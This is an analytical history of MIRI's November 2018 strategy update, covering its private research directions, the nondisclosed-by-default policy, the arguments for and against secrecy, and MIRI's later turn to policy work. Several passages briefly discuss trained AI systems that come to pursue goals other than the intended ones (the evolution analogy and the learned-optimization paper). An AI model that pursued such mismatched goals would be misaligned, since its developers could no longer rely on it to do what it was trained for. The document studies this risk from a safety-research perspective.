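# MIRI's November 2018 strategy update and its nondisclosed-by-default research policy

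## MIRI before November 2018 and what the update announced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history its staff worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. They hoped to solve it before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. On 22 November 2018 MIRI published a blog post, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. The post described a shift towards research that relied on programming, a policy of keeping most results private, and a drive to hire engineers. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the post but noted that other staff had written parts of it (Soares, 2018). Two years later he wrote that the new research push had "largely failed", and MIRI (2024) repeated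 this when it set out its next strategy.

In the meantime, donors, job applicants and other researchers had to judge work they mostly could not read. They had to rely on MIRI's history, its published mathematics, its stated reasons, and its record with money and staff.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The plan was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. By MIRI's account, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the question and decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. Much of its work after that was writing and community-building. According to MIRI's timeline, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI gave rise to the web forum LessWrong. The institute also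 helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

In 2013 the institute took its present name and, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), moved its focus from "movement-building" to technical research. Soares, then a research fellow, succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director on 1 June 2015 (Muehlhauser, *June 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). Yudkowsky stayed on as a senior researcher. The organisation remained small, and before 2017 its long-term plan was to level off at around 13 to 17 research staff.

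### Agent Foundations

MIRI's technical programme dates from December 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* (MIRI, 2014) introduced a report and six supporting papers on topics such as decision theory, learning human values, and corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction). MIRI later renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations". Its researchers did not know in detail how a future AGI would work, so they studied reasoning and decision-making in general, mostly with mathematics.

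Logical induction is the clearest example of what this produced. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten, but ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A ⇒ B.

In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement. So if the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory therefore can't represent the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows all the rules but hasn't finished the calculation, though it works well for uncertainty about a coin toss that nobody saw.

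*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way round this by treating beliefs as prices on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means 10% confidence that it is true. A slow process keeps proving theorems in the background, while traders buy and sell using any strategy that a computer can work out efficiently. The paper's criterion for good reasoning is, roughly, that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

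Suppose, for example, that the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell a share each time, collect 30 cents, and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, gaining an average of 20 cents a share forever. The criterion rules out this unlimited profit, so the price has to settle near 10 cents (assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits). The paper gives an algorithm that meets the criterion and proves that many other desirable properties follow from the criterion. For instance, the reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs over its current ones.

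Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

By 2018 MIRI called the wider subject "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than that world, is made of the same material and can alter herself. The standard theories of rational choice only describe agents like Alexei.

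Outside opinion of this work was mixed, though logical induction improved it considerably. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research agenda and difficulty judging the technical quality of MIRI's output. In October 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years. In its grant write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy attributed the change largely to a highly regarded machine learning researcher's very positive review of the logical induction work, which MIRI had published. Its technical advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research on balance, but it now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable.

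### Deconfusion

In the 2018 update, Soares gave "deconfusion" as the reason people worried about human extinction would spend years on an algorithm that nobody can use. By this he meant getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote in a passage Soares quoted that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without this concept.

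His first illustration of deconfusion was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. At twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that others could learn, even if they were no more able than the mathematicians of 1700.

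Soares took his second illustration from physics. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects by following an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it, and condensed it into three lines. Soares argued that the field could then build properly and quickly.

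Soares thought alignment was still at the notebook stage in 2018, and he gave an example of an idea he could not yet state clearly. No one needs to fear that the Go-playing program AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits appears to count as a representation of the world while a chessboard does not, and he could not explain the difference.

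On this view, logical induction was valuable because by 2016 it let MIRI's researchers write down an idealised theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there could do a few years earlier. This standard of progress is coherent but hard for an outsider to apply. The infinity and Faraday cases are persuasive because everyone knows how they ended. A research group in the middle of such a process has much less to show, and its notebooks would look much the same even if nobody later formalised its ideas as Maxwell did Faraday's.

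### What changed in 2017

Two developments in the year and a half before the update made it possible. The first was that MIRI's senior staff came to think shorter AI timelines were more likely, as *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported in April 2017. MIRI's 2014 agenda had described smarter-than-human systems as possibly "many decades away", a phrase that also appears on the page for MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. By 2017, money and talent were flowing into AI, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI were openly aiming for AGI. AlphaGo had also beaten the best human players without any major conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that fewer breakthroughs might be needed elsewhere.

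The shift was moderate. Staff disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. The shift nevertheless changed MIRI's plans. Soares handed administrative work to the chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, so that he could do more research himself, and MIRI started looking for software engineers. It also began some exploratory projects. Staff could not yet judge how much these might overlap with capabilities research (work on what AI systems can do, as opposed to whether they do what is intended). They planned to keep this work out of public view "at least through late 2017" and review the arrangement in the autumn.

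Shorter timelines explain MIRI's hurry better than they explain its choice of research. Staff reasoned that if AGI came early, it would probably resemble the machine learning systems of the day. Yet during 2017 MIRI cut back the research agenda it had begun in 2016 for such systems. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) attributes this to the problems having proved less obviously tractable than those in its other programmes, and adds that the researchers working on them had left for other projects.

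The second change was that MIRI had much more money. Its December 2017 fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, double the highest of its three targets. Cryptocurrency, then near a peak in price, made up 66% of the total, and the largest gift was about $764,000 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2017 as a whole, MIRI took in about $5.85 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 income, and spent just under $2.1 million. Part of the increase was a windfall, but even without the cryptocurrency, income would have been about 50% higher than in 2016.

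MIRI (2017) had opened the fundraiser with a plan to hire around ten new research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. The money made such a plan affordable and also made it easier for MIRI to keep its research private. Private research makes fundraising harder, and Soares later said MIRI could accept this partly because funding had become less of a constraint.

### The three announcements

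The 2018 update made three announcements. First, MIRI had been pursuing new research directions since 2017, in which staff built software to test their ideas about alignment. Soares described the themes of this work but withheld the technical details. Second, MIRI had decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", arguing that this would speed up the work and lower the risk of helping others build dangerous AI. Third, it wanted to hire programmers. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to make progress only with the help of a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. Applicants needed the ability of a high-end Google programmer and had to move to Berkeley to work on the most exciting projects, but they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

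Soares wrote that most results found at MIRI "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, and that such a decision would usually be based on a specific safety benefit that staff expected from publication. This reversed the usual default, so researchers needed a reason to publish a result but not to withhold it. The policy covered all of MIRI's research, including the older mathematical programme. Six days after the update, MIRI wrote that it had been "increasingly adopting" non-disclosure since early 2017. The practice had started as a temporary arrangement for a few exploratory projects and had become the general rule.

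Work on Agent Foundations continued in parallel, and a fair amount of it stayed public. MIRI (2018) announced in its 26 November newsletter that the full series of posts on embedded agency was online, as the new core introduction to the programme. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists dozens of further posts and results from that year.

The same review gives an early example of how the policy made MIRI's progress harder for outsiders to judge. Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations work, had predicted how much progress the published research would show in 2018, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The results fell short of his predictions in three of the five categories. Work on how an agent can model a world larger than itself, for example, scored 1 against a prediction of 3. But more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, and MIRI warned readers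 not to take the scores as a measure of its overall progress. Readers could not tell whether a low score reflected slow progress or unpublished work. MIRI then stopped registering such predictions because it found it too hard to foresee what it would disclose.

In his closing notes, Soares counted three dedicated teams besides MIRI working on technical alignment: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thought highly of all three and recommended them to job-seekers. He also mentioned good researchers at other institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute.

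## What MIRI reported about the new research

Almost everything outsiders know about the new directions comes from MIRI or from people who worked there. The 2018 update contained no code, proofs or experimental results from the new work, and Soares wrote that MIRI would not share the technical details "anytime soon". Outsiders therefore could not check these accounts. The accounts include bad news as well as good, which is some reason to take them seriously.

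### Three themes

The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had started a precursor to the work around 2015. Soares described three themes.

The most ambitious was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, the search through many possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. Modern machine learning mostly does this by gradient descent. An engineer chooses a measure of error, and the computer works out how a tiny change to each number in a neural network would affect it. The computer then nudges all the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The same method works for images, speech, Go and much else. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable, but designed from the start so that people could understand and aim it. It was not trying to match gradient descent for speed or ease of use. Soares granted that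 many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's had a chance.

The second theme was to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and follow every multiplication, but this doesn't reveal what the network believes or is trying to do, if it believes or tries anything. Older AI programs were easier to read because programmers wrote their symbols and rules by hand, but they worked poorly in messy real-world situations. Soares did not want to go back to that approach. He hoped for something in between, though he did not say which parts of cognition he had in mind.

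The third theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had previously put into a computer environment. Soares did not name the problems. Elsewhere in the update, he gave one example of a question the research might help with, whether there is a loophole-free way to cap how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. With such a cap, a developer could presumably give a system a modest task and know that it was not searching far harder than the task required.

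The purpose of all three was still deconfusion. Soares warned that anyone who found logical induction unexciting would probably feel the same about the new work. He admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Some staff nevertheless hoped that the research would eventually lead to progress on every basic problem of aligning an AGI to perform limited tasks.

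### The case against gradient descent

Soares based his case largely on human evolution. Like gradient descent, natural selection improves things in small steps according to a fixed criterion, without understanding what it is building. Its criterion is passing on genes. It produced brains with their own goals, which correlated with having descendants in the conditions in which humans evolved. Then people became clever enough to invent video games, ice cream and birth control. Someone who uses contraception may understand what evolution selected for and not care about it.

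The worry is that AGI developers would repeat this, training a system to do X and getting a very capable system that pursued a different goal, one that happened to coincide with X during training. Soares thought that even major progress in making existing kinds of system more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

Evolution shows that this kind of failure can happen, but a single case gives little idea of how likely it is. Unlike evolution, AI developers can also examine a half-trained system and change the training if they dislike what they see. Soares did not claim to have a full argument. He wrote that he was still confused about the question and could not say much about large parts of it without talking nonsense.

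In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that shared the update, a user called John_Maxwell argued that MIRI was adding to its own confusion by using "optimization" in two senses. Sometimes MIRI meant what machine learning researchers mean, which is finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and sometimes it meant an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. John_Maxwell thought the two had little in common. The distinction matters because Soares feared that the first kind of optimization would produce a system that does the second, as it apparently did in evolution.

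Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that any alternative to neural networks could avoid their complexity. A neural network is a very flexible model that gradient descent adjusts to fit the data. Steiner argued that any kind of model that can recognise cats or judge positions in Go has to contain a lot of detail. The best one could do, he suggested, might be to organise the detail better, for instance by building the model from reusable units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them. But he noted that one successful network design, the residual network, works well because its designers gave up on having each artificial neuron stand for something a person would recognise.

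I think this is the most serious doubt about the project that anyone raised at the time.

Soares had said that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, so MIRI was not promising an early rival to neural networks. But it hoped for methods that were just as broadly applicable, and these would eventually have to contain as much detail about cats as a network does. Such a system might still be understandable, since programmers understand very large programs one piece at a time. However, the update did not explain in technical terms how MIRI meant to divide a mind into such pieces.

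### Haskell, type theory and the need for engineers

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with a following among mathematically minded programmers. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Before the program runs, the compiler checks that the types fit together and rejects a program that adds a name to a number. Type theory is the branch of logic on which such systems are based. In its richer forms, a type can express a mathematical statement, and a program of that type amounts to a proof of the statement.

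MIRI (2019) told applicants that experience with "dependent" types would be useful. These types can refer to particular values, so a programmer can state that joining a list of m items to a list of n items always gives a list of m + n items, and the compiler will verify it.

Soares worked this way because he thought high-level abstractions let researchers reason coherently about the systems they build. The approach also gave them clear feedback, because code either passes the type check or doesn't, which is valuable in a field where progress is hard to judge. But a type check only confirms that a program meets its specification, and much of the difficulty of alignment is knowing what to specify.

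In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer. His own project was to develop fast programming languages that allow strong formal guarantees about what programs do. MIRI reported that he also contributed ideas to its more engineering-heavy projects. Kmett described himself as working "around the edges", looking for obstacles to remove so that MIRI's main research would go more smoothly. He later left to become head of software at Groq, which makes AI hardware.

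Engineers who hadn't come up with the ideas could still speed up the work by building the test software and the infrastructure for running tests quickly and repeatedly. MIRI had previously needed recruits whose research taste was extremely close to its existing staff's. Soares thought MIRI could relax that requirement somewhat because the new work made it clearer what to do next.

### From "steady and significant" to "largely failed"

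MIRI gave its first full progress report in May 2019, in its review of the previous year. It called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but significantly slower than MIRI would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

By December 2019 Soares was less satisfied. He reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, in that he felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realise they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. He gave the example of noticing that three apparently unrelated problems all needed order theory, the mathematics of relations such as "is at least as large as" or "is contained in". Separate pieces of theory would then turn out to be the same, and the overall theory would become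 simpler.

Soares acknowledged that this description was extremely abstract. He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed that improving his frameworks had taken so much time, but he still expected such results "before too long". The report appeared in a fundraising appeal, so MIRI had some incentive to sound hopeful, but Soares was open about its lack of any concrete result on a core alignment problem.

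A year later, in the December 2020 update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". That research was an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. He gave no separate verdict on the other two themes, but MIRI told its newsletter readers that it was scaling back the new directions as a whole. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

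Soares was unsure why the project had failed. He listed three possible causes, which were mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the inherent difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. If the execution was at fault, another team might succeed with the same ideas, but if the theory was flawed, a second attempt would be pointless. The earlier reports don't show which explanation is right. Slow software development in 2018 fits the first, while the time Soares spent repairing his frameworks in 2019 fits either of the others.

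He used "failure" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He argued that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, because their work would be useless if AGI arrived first. It made sense to drop a project that was moving too slowly for one with a real chance of finishing in time, even if the slow one might have worked eventually. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and they had not become more optimistic about other groups' approaches.

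### The work that stayed public

Readers can partly check these reports against MIRI's public mathematical research. The table compares Garrabrant's forecasts for February to December 2018, from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), with the scores out of 5 he later gave the published results.

| Area | Subject | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Working out what would follow from each option, including those not chosen | 3 | 2 |
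| Embedded world-models | Modelling a world that is larger than the agent and contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | Building a capable agent that can be trusted with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | Preventing parts of a system from working at cross purposes | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Alignment research outside these areas | 2 | 2 |

One large result counted for more than many small ones, and 2018 had no large ones. MIRI called the year's public results interesting but "not groundbreaking". In decision theory, Garrabrant picked a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gives up some of their payoff to model the other. The score for world-models was low partly because Garrabrant counted one result, which he rated a 2, towards 2017. Sam Eisenstat had found it that year, although the write-up came in 2018.

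As MIRI warned, the scores do not measure its overall progress, because they left out research it did not expect to make public in the near future. This also makes them hard to compare with earlier years. World-models scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, the period of logical induction, and 2 in 2017. The drop may not reflect less progress, because MIRI also began withholding more of its work in 2017.

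Soares wrote in the 2018 update that he had stumbled on a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem while working mainly on the new directions. This result from the private period should have been easy for outsiders to check. The problem is how an agent that can build a successor or rewrite itself can be sure that the new version is trustworthy. Löb's theorem limits agents that rely on formal proof, because it implies that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Such an agent can fully trust only successors that use a weaker system than its own, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last.

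Soares promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In May 2019 MIRI still described it as forthcoming. The highlights MIRI listed in December 2019 and December 2020 include neither the paper nor any technical account of the private research. MIRI's timeline of its own history has no such account under later years either, though it does list the strategy essays MIRI published in 2021 and 2022.

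Other work did come out, including *Embedded Agency* in 2018, which Garrabrant and Abram Demski expanded in 2020. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues released *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It examines in detail how training could produce a system that is itself an optimizer, with a goal different from the one it was trained on, which is the danger Soares had illustrated with birth control. Garrabrant considered it about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the main difficulties of alignment, and MIRI was very pleased with the research it prompted elsewhere.

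The two public projects that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 were both mathematical. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. A frame consists of a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair:

A × E → W.

If the agent can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather can be wet or dry, the rule assigns each combination to one of four possible worlds. One can divide the same worlds between agent and environment in other ways. Garrabrant studied how the resulting frames relate to one another, including when one agent counts as part of another.

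Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than its world. Kosoy and Appel instead allow hypotheses that describe only some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Roughly, the agent then chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that its hypothesis permits.

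These publications show that MIRI's researchers were still producing original work under the new policy. They reveal little about the programming projects, because MIRI said its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

### The turn to policy and communications

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, while supporting both the 2017 projects and Agent Foundations on a smaller scale. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022. The release of ChatGPT then led to a much wider public discussion of extinction risk, and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

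This reversed a central part of the 2018 strategy, in which Soares had told readers that MIRI was aiming only at research progress, not outreach or persuasion. One dissenter at MIRI argued in a note to the new strategy that research was still the organisation's greater strength in the medium to long term. Some of the mathematical researchers left. A reader commented on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that a group set up on behalf of several former MIRI members had obtained only relatively small amounts of funding.

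MIRI has since become mainly a campaigning and policy organisation. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced a news and commentary service called AI StopWatch and repeated the call for a global halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's governance researchers had compared four ways governments might respond to advancing AI, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. They also drafted a sample treaty. The LessWrong user rcc (2026) reported in *rcc's Shortform* that MIRI had launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence in November 2026, with plans for a cinema video. The user complained that the video neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it was dangerous.

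MIRI now states on its website that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary. It still thinks people could one day solve alignment, but it does not expect them to do so before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. It proposes stopping AI development altogether until someone solves alignment.

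## The reasons for withholding results, and the objections

Soares wrote that in giving his reasons for the privacy policy he was trying to convey what he believed, not to make an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to adopt the same policy. Some of his reasons concern safety and others the speed of research, so a reader could accept one kind and reject the other.

### Whether alignment research could speed up AI

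The safety argument starts from the assumption that MIRI succeeds. Soares expected MIRI to have most of its impact in futures where its research gave AI developers a principled understanding of how to build optimizers that people can align. He used two examples from mathematics to show how differently this could turn out.

The harmless example is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they make small rounding errors. A computer that kept only two decimal places would store a third as 0.33 and multiply it by three to get 0.99, with no warning that the answer is wrong. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound. A third is stored as 0.33 to 0.34, and three times that is 0.99 to 1.02, which contains the right answer. This gives the user a guarantee but doesn't make the calculation any faster, so publishing it would not help anyone build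 more powerful AI. Soares thought that if MIRI's discoveries were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were easy enough to explain.

His other example is probability theory. Probability theory alone can't sort cat pictures, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. If a theory of alignment led to new kinds of AI in the same way, publishing it might help people build AGI before they knew how to align it. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which other ideas an insight might lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

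The examples show that both outcomes are possible but not how likely each is. MIRI's published work looked harmless, yet MIRI took almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction, even though the algorithm was impractical. The new research directions gave more reason for caution, since anyone building AI would have been interested in a working alternative to gradient descent.

A bigger problem is that the argument includes no criterion for when to stop waiting. Probability theory was centuries old before anyone used it for machine learning. If nobody can foresee where an idea leads, another year of thinking about it privately may not help much, and a strict version of the policy would keep almost everything private forever.

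A researcher on a later MIRI project described the trade-off with a rough number. Suppose a team has a probability p of achieving something worth B, and sharing its ideas brings a 15% chance of speeding up AI and doing harm H, whether or not the team succeeds. The expected value of an open project is then

pB − 0.15H.

If B and H are equal, the project does more harm than good unless the team's chance of success is above 15%. An inexperienced team with a 5% chance should work privately or not at all. But the researcher pointed out that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases, so the answer depends heavily on whose judgement one trusts. As the project went on, the researcher came to want it to be less private, because the team now had concrete research directions and needed feedback on them.

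Soares conceded that the worry matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning is about to produce AGI, MIRI's ideas have little time to inspire a rival approach and would matter mainly where people could apply them directly to deep learning systems. Many at MIRI found this at least plausible. But staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares was not comfortable with a plan that was safe only if AGI came soon.

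Withholding results makes sense as a hedge, but it fits awkwardly with MIRI's sense of urgency, because leaking useful ideas is most dangerous if AGI is far off, when there is the least need to hurry. For anyone who expected AGI soon, the main reason to accept the policy was therefore MIRI's other claim, that privacy would make the research faster.

### Thinking without an audience

Soares's main argument about speed was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that an alignment idea might help capabilities. Checking for this takes effort, and they usually hadn't done it when an idea was beginning to form. So, he wrote, many of them flinched away from having the idea at all. He thought they were avoiding a wide area that might contain most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. Under the new policy, they could have the idea first, discuss it with colleagues, and consider the danger only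 before releasing it more widely.

His evidence was researchers' reports about their own thinking, including his. MIRI had held "closed" retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious approval process and everyone's active support. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

These reports are believable but weak evidence for a policy covering most of the organisation's research. A retreat also takes people away from email and routine and brings them together with colleagues who want to talk about the same problem. To isolate the effect of secrecy, MIRI would have needed similar retreats without the promise of privacy, and Soares mentioned no such comparison. The participants also knew what the privacy was for, and the freer thinking they reported does not necessarily lead to better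 ideas.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, found this argument surprising and asked under Bensinger's post whether it matched other people's experience. David Manheim replied that it "very much" did, pointing to a parallel problem in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some of their work in public because it might prompt bad actors to look into the same things. Manheim said the issues were different, but that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss had a real drawback.

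Manheim's experience supports Soares's description of the problem more than his solution. MIRI's policy puts the barrier between the organisation and outsiders instead of within each researcher's thinking, but staff still have to remember what they may say whenever they talk to someone outside.

Soares also thought privacy helped people focus, although he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He wrote that early-stage science has often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating their ideas into everyone else's language. Startup founders also report that working in secret helps them concentrate. Pace found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolated work in the 1940s with giving him a confidence that did not depend on consensus or fashion.

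Such examples suffer from a selection effect, since people rarely quote the isolated researchers who got nowhere. Researchers can also focus without secrecy by putting off writing papers, and Soares was already encouraging staff to treat exposition as a secondary priority even in their public work.

### Unfinished ideas and later release

Soares doubted that outsiders would lose much. He argued that practising machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices), and that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He accepted part of the blame and apologised that his academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about. In his view, most scientists could ignore the current research until someone had distilled it, as they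 could with Faraday's notebooks.

This reason is in tension with the safety argument, because ideas too obscure to help other alignment researchers are probably also too obscure to help anyone build AGI. Both reasons can apply to the same idea only if it is useless to readers today but could lead to something important in five or ten years.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on Bensinger's post, objected that Soares had left out future researchers. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet in the field. A bright young person who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work to find out whether they had the ability, and would arrive having thought "along the right lines for years". Hobson suggested that once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe, it should put material online, even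 as rough scraps, because dedicated readers would still work through them. He did not want MIRI to broadcast its discussions.

That answers Soares's complaint that exposition takes too much time, at least for results MIRI judged safe. It doesn't help with results whose safety MIRI couldn't judge. Soares had accepted that recruitment would suffer, but he was thinking mostly of fewer chances to try out collaborations, while Hobson was describing people who might never reach that stage.

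The last reason was that MIRI could release a result later but could not take it back. Waiting would let it decide which findings to develop further and whether to share them with the public, another closed safety group, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares expected MIRI to make these decisions better once it understood more.

He also gave the counterargument that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to waste effort rediscovering it. If AGI arrived before MIRI published, the option to publish would be worth nothing. The option also loses value when the people who understand an unpublished result leave or move on to other work, as happened after the main project failed.

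### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy and expected them to be substantial. They were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research.

| Cost | MIRI's expectation |
|---|---|
| Attracting and evaluating new researchers would be harder | It would work hard to make up some of the loss |
| Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from MIRI's insights as they arose | It was not very worried |
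| Visitors, remote scholars and other researchers would give less useful feedback | It would probably pay in full |
| Raising money and getting other support would be harder | It would probably pay in full |
| Keeping research private would have social and logistical costs | It would probably pay in full |

He nevertheless expected a "significant net speed-up". He did not estimate its size, so he described the drawbacks much more specifically than the benefit.

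TurnTrout, a LessWrong user planning a dissertation on limited-impact AI systems and corrigibility, objected to the drawback that worried MIRI least. He commented that it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights about some new kind of optimization, though he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had called the loss of collaboration with such people a "real cost" and invited them to get in touch or consider joining. The offer was reasonable for someone willing to move to Berkeley, but much less useful to a student who needed to publish.

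John_Maxwell argued that duplication could be valuable, quoting a description of NASA giving the same software specification to three independent teams. The spacecraft runs all three programs and goes with the majority when they disagree, because the teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake in the same place. Similarly, several independent alignment teams would be unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. He added that this works best if researchers can put aside their egos and combine the best parts of each approach, which he called "a big if".

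Privacy helps keep teams independent, but NASA's method works because all three programs get a vote. If one team never shows its results to the others, nobody can compare all the results or notice where they disagree.

Pace thought closed-by-default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of AI alignment, but sensible for an organisation wholly focused on research progress. Soares agreed. He believed that outreach and field-building already made up a large majority of the research activity motivated by concern about AGI, and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the core problems. This defence no longer applied once MIRI turned to public communication a few years later.

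A supporter writing about a year after the announcement doubted that MIRI had lost much feedback, because most of academia and industry had ignored its work while it was open. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. But one good outside review can matter a great deal, as a review of MIRI's published work did for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

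Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI's policy as a break with computer science's tradition of openness, and the most extreme response its reporters had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work. It noted that OpenAI had also said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences.

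The policy generated less data than Clark might have hoped. Other organisations could see what happened to MIRI's public output and hiring, but not whether its researchers had better ideas in private or whether the policy kept anything dangerous from spreading.

### How the policy worked in practice

MIRI applied the policy flexibly. When Evan Hubinger joined in 2019, he announced that his research would be public by default and that MIRI had agreed this was a reasonable exception. He worked on "inner alignment", the problem of avoiding the mismatched goals described in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He wanted to share his research because he strongly believed in collaborating with both the safety and machine learning communities, but he would still review it for possible harms first.

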